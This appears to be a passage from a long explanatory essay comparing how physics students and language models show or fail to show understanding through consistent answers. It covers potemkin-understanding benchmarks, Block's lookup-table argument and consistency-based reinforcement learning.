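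A student who guessed at random would score 28% of the maximum on average. Each question has five options, so three random choices would all match 4% of the time, and exactly two would match 48% of the time.

The researchers gave the test to 168 first-year students at one upper secondary school, before and after their first physics course. One of the measures below is stricter than the agreement score because it gives points only for matching answers that are also correct.

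| Measure | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 22% | 61% |
| Average agreement score, right or wrong | 67% | 81% |
| Average agreement score, correct answers only | 18% | 57% |
| Students classed as consistent (agreement of 85% or more) | 11% | 42% |
| Students classed as inconsistent (agreement below 60%) | 24% | 9% |

Before the course, the students got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, yet their answers matched across formats far more often than guesses would. Most could read the formats well enough to pick the same wrong idea in two or three of them. Nieminen and co-authors concluded that the ability to interpret several representations is necessary but not sufficient for a correct understanding of physics.

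The individual questions show this more clearly. One set asks which forces act on a tennis ball in flight after a player has hit it. A common mistake is to include a leftover force from the hit. Before the course, the agreement score on this set was 86%, but the score for correct agreement was only 2%. After the course, agreement was about the same, at 84%, and correct agreement had risen to 60%. The students had replaced one connected idea with another, so a memorised-pieces account does not describe their thinking before the course.

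The case is stronger for the question closest to free fall, which uses words, arrows and a graph to ask about the forces on a steel ball thrown straight up. Before the course, the agreement score was 27%, no better than random guessing, and the score for correct agreement was zero. Students may not have been guessing, but they usually did not carry the idea they chose in one format over to the others. The graph format alone cannot explain this, because the score was 74% on a question about a spaceship that also used a graph. After the course, agreement on the steel ball question rose to 60%, still the lowest of the nine sets.

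So the same class had a coherent wrong idea about one flying ball and scattered ideas about another. Neither a general verdict that a student "has memorised physics" nor a single consistency score for the whole test would show this difference.

Format had some effect on students' answers even when they knew the physics. On the truck question after the course, 97% chose the right bar chart and 96% the right sentence, but only 83% chose the right arrows. At least some of the students who chose the wrong arrows knew that the forces were equal, yet under step 2 of the argument they would count as lacking understanding.

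The correct answers seem to have come from sound reasoning. In a check on 104 students, 92% of the correct choices came with a correct written explanation, and 3% with a wrong one. A correct explanation also accompanied 7% of the incorrect choices, and Nieminen and co-authors thought some of these students had copied the wrong letter onto the answer sheet.

The dissertation also corrects the 2010 article's claim that scientifically correct consistency is a demanding skill that an ordinary test score does not directly predict. Nieminen later found a correlation of 0.96 between the two scores before the course and 0.98 after it. (A correlation of 1 would mean that they ranked the students identically.) A consistency score that requires correct answers therefore adds almost nothing to the ordinary score, and only the version that ignores correctness provides separate information.

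### Consistency before teaching and later learning

If coordinating representations is part of understanding, students who are good at it should find it easier to learn new concepts. Nieminen and colleagues tested this on 131 first-year students. They measured learning by normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a student achieves. A student who goes from 40% to 70% has made up half of the missing 60 points, a gain of 0.5.

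Students' agreement scores before the course correlated with their gains on the full Force Concept Inventory (r = 0.51). The quarter of students with the lowest agreement scores had an average gain of 0.25, and the quarter with the highest had 0.52. Initial knowledge of forces predicted gains less well (r = 0.33). These results fit Beichner's finding that the questions on translating between graphs best separated strong students from weak ones.

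Able students may be both more consistent and quicker to learn, which would also explain the result. A test of general scientific reasoning predicted gains just as well, with a correlation of 0.52, and reasoning and agreement had a correlation of 0.45 with each other. Given these figures, the correlation between agreement and learning would be smaller among students with equal reasoning scores, but still about 0.36.

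A teaching experiment could show whether consistency causes learning, and the dissertation includes a small one. At two other schools, 28 students did seven extra exercises on moving between representations, taking up 4% to 7% of lesson time. Their gains were about twice those of 22 students who had taken the same courses with the same teachers a year earlier. With so few students, though, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The exercises also addressed common mistakes about forces, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of the representations.

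The main results come from a narrow sample. According to PhysPort, a website that catalogues physics tests, more than 400 students have taken this one, all at a single Finnish school. Savinainen, who co-wrote the test, taught all the students in the 2010 and 2012 studies and emphasised multiple representations in class. The school also had a strong academic record. The test compares formats, so it does not show whether students could relate one graph to another that plots its derivative.

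### Why an exam that works for people may fail for a model

In research on language models, the closest counterpart to the memorised-pieces view comes from Mancoridis and colleagues, who argue that exams made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner could catch the mistake from either the definition or the poems.

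The formal version treats a concept as a rule that sorts statements and examples into valid and invalid. Each way of interpreting the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to whatever it counts as valid and 0 to everything else. One function, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people can have, right or wrong. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S that meets this condition:

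if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets every keystone question right must have the correct interpretation everywhere. Suppose people could have only three ideas about the velocity of the ball thrown up at 20 m/s: the correct straight line, the V that shows speed, and a copy of the height curve. Asking for the velocity after 3 seconds would then be a keystone on its own, because the correct line gives −10 m/s, the V gives +10 m/s and the copied curve gives +15 m/s. Asking for the acceleration would be a poor keystone, because students with any of the three ideas could answer −10 m/s².

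Suppose that a model answers −10 m/s for the velocity after 3 seconds but gives a positive velocity after 3.5 seconds. No student in the example could give both answers. The model has passed the keystone without having the correct interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were false fronts made to look like real settlements. They show that keystones are valid for models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. A weaker condition is enough, which is that people can have every misunderstanding that a model can have.

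The paper's opening example is GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it recognised that they did not. The model could explain the scheme and recognise a rhyme, but it did not use these abilities when writing.

### Right definitions and wrong uses

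To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They used each concept's definition as its keystone. When a model defined a concept correctly, they checked whether it could also use the concept in three tasks: classifying examples as genuine or not, generating an example that met certain requirements, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

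The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly, but the published rates are on two different scales. Random guessing would misclassify half the examples, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to give guessing a potemkin rate of 1. They did not double the error rates for the other two tasks.

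| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The models made the fewest errors when classifying, although the published scale makes it look like their worst task. After defining a concept correctly, they used it correctly between 60% and 73% of the time. That is much less often than an examiner would expect from the definitions, but much more often than if being able to define a concept were unrelated to being able to use it. Under the working definitions, the models' knowledge falls between memorised and understood.

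The failures may not all be *potemkins* in the formal sense. The definition requires a misunderstanding that people do not have, but the published rate counts every wrong answer that follows a correct definition. To separate the two, researchers would need to know how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues addressed this only with examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, people who understood the concept would not make.

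A human comparison matters because some of the tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One game theory task is to construct a game with nine possible outcomes, no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better unless someone else does worse. A student who understands the concept might still need several attempts. Two of the seven models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL, failed every game theory generation task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when generating examples of psychological biases. Each of these results comes from about ten answers, since the researchers collected only one answer per concept from each model.

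The classification tasks have a different problem, because some of their labels depend on judgement. For psychological biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the majority view of three experts. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, was wrong about 41% of the time on these posts but 9% of the time on game theory, where the answers are mathematical. Some of that gap may come from disagreement about whether a post shows biases such as "naive cynicism".

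A definition is not always a keystone for people either. The Chilean student who said that velocity is the derivative of position and then misread the graph could state the relation correctly but couldn't use it. Many exams ask for applications as well as definitions for this reason.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications. They then checked whether the model could answer all of ten further questions correctly, and found only modest improvement. That counts against the idea that definitions were too easy a test. But ten out of ten is a demanding target, because a model that was right 90% of the time would reach it only about a third of the time.

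### When models disagree with themselves

A model that fails to apply a definition might be consistently applying a slightly wrong idea of the concept, like the students with the tennis ball, or it might have conflicting ideas of the concept, as the memorised-pieces view would suggest. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five genuine examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own example and asked whether it was genuine.

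The "incoherence" score is the share of cases where the model's verdict conflicted with what it had been asked to produce, again doubled so that 1 matches random guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means a conflict in about 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, or about 1.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, although it failed about 24% of the classification tasks, 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Conflicting ideas can hardly explain those failures, unless the examples it made up for itself were much easier than the benchmark's. The failures look more like the result of consistent mistakes, overly demanding tasks or disputed labels. The case for conflicting ideas is much stronger for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.61, though some of their contradictions could come from ordinary variation between runs.

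A further experiment tried to measure potemkins without human labels. When a model correctly answered a question from a broad multiple-choice exam, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and make a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then graded both versions, and every grade that differed from the expected one counted as a failure. About 31% of the grades were failures, giving an average rate of 0.62 after doubling.

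The two measures give very different pictures of the same models:

| Model | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

If both measures captured how far a model's knowledge consists of unconnected pieces, models that score high on one should tend to score high on the other. Instead, the correlation across the nine models is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish that the measures are negatively related, but there is no sign that they measure the same thing.

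The automated procedure can go wrong in more ways. A model can write a confusing question, make a slip in its answer, fail to put a real error into the altered version, or grade badly. A model that sets itself harder questions will probably score worse, regardless of what it understands. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound, arguing that a wrong grade reveals a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading. But if the model fails to introduce an error and the altered answer is still correct, a grade of "correct" is accurate yet counts as a failure.

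Their own example shows that a contradiction reveals little about where the error is. A Claude model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answered that they were third cousins, then did not agree with that answer when grading it. The answer was correct, so the mistake was in the grading. The grandfathers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and the two people at the reunion, one generation further down, are third cousins.

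All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025. The three built to reason at length before answering (o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) gave contradictory answers in at most 8% of cases on the incoherence test, so GPT-4o's 32% is a poor guide to the reasoning models that came after it.

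## The case that inconsistent answers can hide real knowledge

People also contradict themselves when they have the right knowledge but a question does not bring it to mind. Hammer, Elby and colleagues describe an example in *Resources, framing, and transfer*. Sherry, a trainee primary-school teacher, was in a class discussing how big a mirror must be to show a person's whole body. She said it had to be as tall as the person, and she held to this when others in her group argued from reflection that half the height would do. The next week she told them that the mirror she used every day was about half her height and showed her whole body.

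If cases like Sherry's are common, step 2 of the argument from inconsistency to memorisation fails, because someone can know enough to notice a conflict and still miss it.

### Small ideas and the questions that trigger them

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, set out the main theory behind this view in 1993 and called it "knowledge in pieces". The pieces are small generalisations from everyday experience, unlike those in the memorised-pieces view. One example is the idea that an effect lasts only as long as the effort behind it. Each piece is useful in some situations and misleading in others.

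David Hammer and others built on this work and called the small ideas "resources". In *Student resources for learning introductory physics* (2000), Hammer argued that research on students' difficulties and misconceptions had been productive but could reveal only a limited amount about what students know and how they learn.

Hammer and colleagues use one of diSessa's examples to show how resources produce contradictions. Many students say that a ball thrown straight up has an upward force on it, which fades as the ball slows. By that reasoning, the force should be gone when the ball stops at the top. But when an interviewer asks about the top, many of the same students say that equal upward and downward forces act on the ball.

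On the resources account, a rising ball brings to mind the idea that motion needs continued effort, while a ball momentarily at rest at the top brings to mind balance. Both ideas lead to wrong answers, since gravity alone acts on a ball in free fall. Switching between them could partly explain why Nieminen's students gave especially inconsistent answers about a steel ball thrown upwards. If the students had one fixed misconception, it would be hard to explain why they drop it so quickly.

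*A critical review of pre-post surveys designed to measure student epistemology* (2025) summarises the resources framework, in which novices already have some of the resources that experts build on, and experts sometimes reason like novices and get wrong answers. In this theory, then, contradiction is not limited to beginners.

### Slope in one question, height in the next

The same thing can happen with graphs. Suppose a student has the height graph of the ball thrown up at 20 m/s. If asked when the ball is moving fastest on the way up, the student looks for the steepest slope and correctly answers "at the start". If then asked when its velocity is greatest, the student looks for the greatest height instead and answers "at 2 seconds", when the velocity is zero. *Using math in physics* (2023) links this confusion to a wider difficulty in distinguishing a value, a change in that value and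 its rate of change.

Elby, in *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism*, explains how someone can know the right method but use it only some of the time. An expert who reads the height of a position graph as position automatically reads its slope as velocity too. A novice may know both readings but think of only one at a time. Elby proposes that students tend to take the most eye-catching feature of a graph literally, for example by reading a hill on the graph as a hill on the road, or the point where two lines cross as two cars meeting.

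This idea leads to a prediction. Suppose two cars start side by side and both move forward for 4 seconds. Car A slows steadily from 20 m/s to rest, while car B speeds up steadily from rest to 20 m/s. Their velocity graphs cross at 2 seconds, when both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, but by then A has covered 30 metres and B only 10. A student who misreads the velocity graph as a position graph will wrongly say that the cars move in opposite directions and that they meet at 2 seconds. If students simply waver between the right reading and the wrong one, there is no reason to expect one mistake more often than the other. Elby assumed that the crossing is what catches the eye, and so predicted more mistakes about the cars meeting than about their direction.

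Elby checked this with questions of the same kind in a summer class and at a high school in Virginia:

| Students' answers | Summer class (9 students) | High school (67 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | 49 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Only the crossing wrong | 6 | 7 |
| Only the direction wrong | 0 | 2 |

Of the 15 students who made exactly one mistake, 13 made it about the crossing. If the two mistakes were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But the summer question listed "the cars cross" among its answer options, and the high-school homework never asked directly about direction, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Elby presents both studies as pilots.

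The high-school results also contain evidence of connected ideas. Eleven students were wrong about direction and 16 about the crossing. If these mistakes were unrelated, about 2 or 3 students would be expected to make both, but 9 did. Some of those 9 probably read the whole graph as a position graph. Elby replies that the resources view allows for consistent mistakes, because small ideas can come to mind together. That is reasonable, but the view then fits both consistent and inconsistent answers. Researchers can test it only by predicting in advance which questions will produce consistent answers and which will not.

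### Rebuilding a forgotten equation

Interviews in which students' memory failed give more direct evidence that their ideas are linked. In *I forgot the formula*, Gifford, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) analysed one-hour interviews with 18 students, half from a community college and half from an elite private university. The students thought aloud while answering electricity questions that required no calculation.

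One question showed four circuits, each with one or two light bulbs and a charged capacitor, a device that stores electric charge on two plates. The capacitors were identical except that one had half the gap between its plates. All four circuits were switched on for 1 second, and students had to say which capacitor would have the most charge left and which the least. The quickest method uses the time constant, which measures how slowly a capacitor discharges and equals RC, the resistance times the capacitance (the charge stored per volt).

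Eleven students forgot a relevant equation or how one quantity depended on another, and one of them did so twice, making 12 cases. In 6 cases, the student remembered part of the equation or relationship. One of these students then suddenly recalled the rest, and another chose between two versions without explaining why. In the other 4 of those 6 cases, the students tried to work out the missing part from how the quantities ought to behave.

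Gabi, a physics undergraduate, could not remember whether the time constant was RC or 1/RC. Gabi ruled out 1/RC by reasoning that the discharge should take longer with a larger resistance, and also with a larger capacitance, because the capacitor would then hold more charge at the same voltage. Tom, a graduate student, settled the question in much the same way. Gabi later worked out that a narrower gap between the capacitor's plates gives a larger capacitance. Rene, also a graduate student, wrongly remembered capacitance as increasing with the gap, and tried but failed to find a reason for it.

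Of the 6 cases where students had forgotten the whole relation, Gifford and colleagues attribute 3 mainly to the interviewer's help. Two students, Sam and Riley, switched to a physical picture of moving electrons. Sam correctly named the capacitors with the most and least charge left, but Riley did not.

The last student, Blake, first imagined electrons jumping across the gap and concluded that a narrower gap would mean a smaller capacitance. Two equations Blake remembered then gave the opposite result. When the interviewer asked why, Blake compared the two arguments, found a physical reason that agreed with the equations and rejected the first answer.

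These interviews show that students can use links between ideas without being told to, even when they have forgotten the formula. They do not show that links often go unused, because Gabi and Tom used theirs as soon as they needed them. The study did not test whether Gabi's reasoning would have stayed hidden if Gabi had remembered RC. To show that a student had a link but did not use it, researchers would need a task on which the student failed to use the link, followed by a prompt after which the same student used it. Sherry's mirror comes closer to this, although it is a single anecdote. Gifford and colleagues also warn that their students' reasoning may not be typical of how students reason outside an interview.

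### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists describe knowledge that does not show in behaviour by distinguishing competence (what a person, animal or machine knows) from performance (what it does when tested). Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, where it explains how a native speaker can say "I swimmed yesterday" and still know the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish what a system knows from what it does when they compare people with machines, as psychologists already do when they study infants. Babies have poor control of their hands, so they drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at an unsupported object that seems to float, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

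Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. Research on image classifiers, programs that attach labels to pictures, illustrates the second. Some classifiers label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels are less absurd than they look, because the program has to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

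This kind of defence could excuse any failure unless some evidence can count against it. Firestone gives a case where the competence does seem to be missing. Researchers trained nine image classifiers to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and all nine did little or no better than chance. The obvious constraints don't explain this failure, because the classifiers had only two answers to choose from and the researchers had ruled out blurry vision as the cause.

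A fair judgment of language models also requires a realistic human standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Most of the engineering students in Valparaíso contradicted themselves at least once, so if a single contradiction proves that a language model lacks understanding, it proves the same about them.

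### How a capable model could contradict itself

Firestone's examples are image classifiers, and diSessa's theory is about human minds, so neither shows that language models have hidden knowledge of physics. But the distinction suggests four features of a test that could make a model contradict itself even if it knew how the three free-fall graphs are related.

Asking for each graph in a separate conversation can produce inconsistent answers even when a model understands the motion. A student can compare the drawings, but a model in a new conversation ordinarily cannot see its earlier answer. If the question does not say which direction is positive, the model might choose upward in one conversation and downward in the next. It would then give v = 20 − 10t and a = +10, which are each correct for the direction chosen but inconsistent with each other.

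Inconsistent answers can also result from a test that leaves no room to work. A model writes one token at a time, so an instruction to reply with a single number takes away the written steps it could have used to calculate and check the answer. Students would also make more slips if they had to call out a velocity without using paper.

An unfamiliar output format can have a similar effect. A model that has to produce a graph as plotting code or a long list of coordinates may make an error that has nothing to do with motion. Asking the model to describe the same graph in words would help show where the error came from.

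Sensitivity to the prompt is harder to excuse. If one question asks "how fast" the ball is moving and another asks for its velocity, a V-shaped graph may be correct for the first and a straight line for the second, because the questions are ambiguous and "how fast" can mean speed. But if the model changes its answer when the ball becomes a stone, the inconsistency is hard to call a mere performance problem, since part of understanding free fall is knowing that such details make no difference.

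### Whether unused knowledge counts as understanding

A defender of the memorised-pieces view can accept all of this and still reply that knowledge is not understanding if people fail to use it when they need it. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from mathematics teaching that supports this reply. Primary-school children heard about a boat carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and had to give the captain's age. Most combined the two numbers. The children surely knew that livestock does not determine anyone's age, but that knowledge did not improve their answers.

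Knowledge like this fits both working definitions. It counts as memorised because the children do not use it to check their answers, and as understood because they could use it that way. The definitions separate the two cases only if they specify how much help is allowed. Someone who checks the graphs without a reminder has a stronger claim to understanding than someone who checks them only when told to. A person who relies on a model's first answer needs the model to check it without a reminder.

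Supporters of the resources view can accept this, since they also think that an expert's ideas are better connected than a novice's. But they have a different view of what the novice lacks, and therefore of what a teacher should do. If the student has only memorised answers, the teacher has to build the link between the graphs, whereas a student who has the link but does not think of it needs help recalling it and making a habit of using it.

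Hammer and colleagues give an example of the second approach. A physics student called Louis had memorised the textbook and the homework solutions, and scored 36% on an exam. His instructor advised him to study as if he were explaining the material to a ten-year-old. On a make-up exam a week and a half later, Louis scored 84%, although he said he had studied less. But his gain was the largest among the 42 students who took the make-up exam, and Hammer and colleagues call such a response atypical. Louis also reviewed the solutions using his own analogy, so he may have gained new understanding as well as used what he already had.

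### What an instruction to check should do

The two views imply different results when someone with conflicting free-fall graphs is told to check their slopes. If the person knows how the graphs are related but did not think to use that knowledge, the instruction should be enough for them to find and fix the conflict. If they have only memorised separate answers, they would probably leave the graphs unchanged or change them haphazardly.

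The instruction must not teach the link it is meant to test. "Check the slopes of your graphs" requires the person to remember what a slope represents, while "the slope of the height graph is the velocity" tells them. A larger hint makes a successful repair harder to interpret. In *Exploring Students' Understanding of Linear and Quadratic Relationships* (2025), two students, Fania and Bianca, compared a curved height graph of a thrown ball with a straight one and worked out that the ball gained less height in each successive second. They may have known enough to reason this way all along, or they may have learned something from the second graph.

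The repaired graphs also don't have to be correct. Someone who has drawn the V-shaped velocity graph and a flat acceleration at −10 m/s² could redraw the velocity as a straight line, making both graphs right. They could also keep the V and change the acceleration to jump from −10 to +10 at the top of the flight. The new acceleration graph would be wrong about gravity, but it would show that they could use the derivative link.

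## The case that consistent answers can come from memory

A student who draws three matching graphs may have memorised them. Physics textbooks often print the position, velocity and acceleration graphs of a thrown ball next to each other, so a student can learn the parabola, the sloping line and the flat line as one picture. Students needed to draw only the shapes in Montecinos's task, so a student who remembered the picture could have drawn all three correctly without thinking about slope.

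Changing the launch speed does little to prevent this. Someone who also remembers that the ball peaks after v₀/g seconds, at a height of v₀²/(2g), can relabel the picture for a throw at 30 m/s by putting the peak at 3 seconds and 45 metres, with g rounded to 10 m/s². On this third view, passing the free-fall check is weak evidence of understanding.

### Block's machine with stored replies

Ned Block gave the argument its most general form in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), with the machine known as Blockhead. He considers an hour-long typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour, so a large team could, in principle, list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly and store the list in a machine.

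When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the next sentence of one of them. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply.

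The same machine could pass any free-fall test of fixed length. Its answers about velocity would be consistent with its answers about acceleration because the team had made them consistent, even though the machine never compares two graphs.

Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly does not guarantee intelligence, by which he means thought or reason. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His claim is about what is logically possible. He considers an estimate that the machine would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that his argument does not require that anyone could build it.

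The argument also does not show that people or today's language models look up their replies. Nor does it show that a mind has to work like a human one, and Block allows that Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent. Good answers can still be evidence of intelligence, as long as there is no reason to suspect that they are borrowed. Block gives an example of borrowing in which a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his games look brilliant to anyone who doesn't know his method.

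Some philosophers and computer scientists reject even the limited conclusion. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that if scientists had a working computer model of a mind, another program could convert it into a table of its responses, so nobody would have to write the replies by hand. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original model with mental states should credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

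### Matching answers under a wrong rule

Consistent answers can also come from a wrong rule that someone applies everywhere, as with Nieminen's students and the tennis ball. In *Words vs. graphs*, Smith, Griffin and colleagues (2016) found many more cases at three schools with the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a 47-question concept inventory. One question asks in words what force would keep a sled moving to the right and speeding up at a steady rate. Another describes a car moving in the same way and asks for a graph of the force.

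Force is proportional to acceleration, so the correct answer to both questions is a constant force. A student who thinks force is proportional to velocity will choose an increasing force in the written question and a rising line in the graph question.

| School | Students | Both answers fit the wrong rule, before teaching | Both answers fit the wrong rule, after teaching | Both answers right, after teaching |
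|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 181 | 124 | 39 |
| 2 | 180 | 146 | 37 | 103 |
| 3 | 340 | 286 | 49 | 224 |

Before teaching, 86% of the students in the table gave matching wrong answers. A test that scored only consistency would have passed them all.

These counts are weaker evidence that each student connected the two questions. At School 1, the answers matched for 95% of students before teaching. But nearly everyone chose the same wrong answer to each question, so 91% would have matched by chance. After teaching, 84% matched, compared with 59% expected by chance. Smith and colleagues therefore report that coherence within students increased, even though fewer pairs of answers matched. Their tables also leave out rare answers, which probably makes the students look more consistent than they were.

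Students' verbal and graph answers matched less often when the object moved to the left. At School 3 before teaching, 298 students gave the wrong-rule answer in words for the sled speeding up to the right, and 286 of them (96%) chose the matching graph. For motion to the left, 160 of 229 (70%) did. Most of the others chose graphs that Smith and colleagues associate with different mistakes, such as treating the graph as a picture. Some students may have had no rule about force and velocity and simply linked "speeding up" with a line that goes up.

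### Differentiating without thinking about motion

A student who knows some calculus can produce consistent graphs by algebra alone. To differentiate a power of t, the student multiplies by the exponent and then lowers the exponent by one. Applying this rule to y = 20t − 5t² gives v = 20 − 10t, and applying it again gives a = −10.

If the student copies the first equation with the wrong sign, as y = 20t + 5t², the same procedure gives v = 20 + 10t and a = +10. The three graphs pass every slope check, but they describe a ball that leaves the hand and keeps gaining speed upwards. Someone thinking about a real ball would notice that this is absurd. Some of the students Urrutia and colleagues interviewed worked this way.

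This student is a difficult case for the working definition of understanding, because they can derive one graph from another and could check a graph the same way. They understand a relation between functions, but may not understand the motion. An examiner could find out by asking what the ball is doing when v = 0, or whether a thrown ball could move as the graphs show.

### Training a model to agree with itself

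Developers can make a language model more consistent by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that agree with each other. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. In one version, majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one.

Suppose a model draws the V-shaped velocity graph in 6 of 10 attempts and the correct straight line in 4. Training that uses majority voting rewards the V. If training continues until the model always draws the V, consistency across repeated runs reaches 100% and accuracy falls from 40% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

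Experiments have produced similar failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that training by majority vote improved only models already specialised in mathematics. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained this way on competition mathematics quickly reached maximum agreement, but its accuracy levelled off too.

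Training on reworded questions can fail in the same way. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they trained it only to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy dropped to chance.

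They then rewarded correct answers as well. On one set of 158 questions, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second set, the share fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. On the first set, the model became more consistent without answering more questions correctly, so the gain in consistency alone doesn't show that it learned more about X-rays.

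Accuracy sometimes rises with consistency. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) rewarded a model for giving the same answer when the options appeared in a different order, but only if the answer was correct. Compared with training on correctness alone, this raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics questions. But accuracy can also rise while consistency falls. Training on correctness alone had raised accuracy while making the model's written reasoning agree less often with its final answer.

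*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) reports substantial gains from rewarding consistent answers to logically equivalent questions about an image, without requiring a strict match to known answers. Such rewards can help, especially when the model's usual answer is already right. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a related pattern across models and datasets, in which accuracy and consistency across rewordings had a correlation of 0.79 for larger models but −0.51 for smaller ones.

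These methods mostly reward a model for giving the same answer more than once. If a developer instead rewarded position, velocity and acceleration graphs for matching one another as derivatives, a model could still earn the reward by answering every question with zero for all three. Those graphs are consistent, since they describe an object at rest, but they are wrong for every throw.

### How quickly a table grows

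The main reply to Block is that memorising answers soon takes too much space. Suppose an object moves along a line in five segments of 2 seconds each, with a constant acceleration of −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 m/s² in each segment. That allows 6⁵ = 7,776 acceleration graphs. The velocity and position graphs also depend on the starting velocity and starting position. With 20 possible values for each of these, there are 7,776 × 20 × 20 = 3,110,400 different sets of three graphs.

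| Segments | Acceleration graphs | Sets of three graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 3.1 million |
| 10 | 60 million | 24 billion |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

A student could not memorise the five-segment sets, but a computer could store them easily. Each extra segment makes the table six times as long, so storage soon becomes a problem for computers too.

A rule for working out the graphs stays the same length. If a segment starts at position x with velocity v and has acceleration a, then 2 seconds later:

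new velocity = v + 2a

new position = x + 2v + 2a

For example, an object that starts at zero with a velocity of 4 m/s and an acceleration of −2 m/s² comes to rest at 4 metres. If it then accelerates at 3 m/s², it reaches 10 metres with a velocity of 6 m/s. The same two lines work for any number of segments and any starting values.

Levesque makes this argument with addition in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* A person who cannot add sits in a room and is given lists of twenty 10-digit numbers to sum. A book of every possible sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10¹⁰⁰. But a pamphlet could hold a small table for adding single digits and instructions for carrying and working through the columns. Someone who memorised the pamphlet would get every sum right.

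*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that distinguishes tables from rules. A table with m entries of b bits each takes up mb bits, and its score is log₂ m divided by mb. As the table grows, mb grows much faster than log₂ m, so the score approaches zero.

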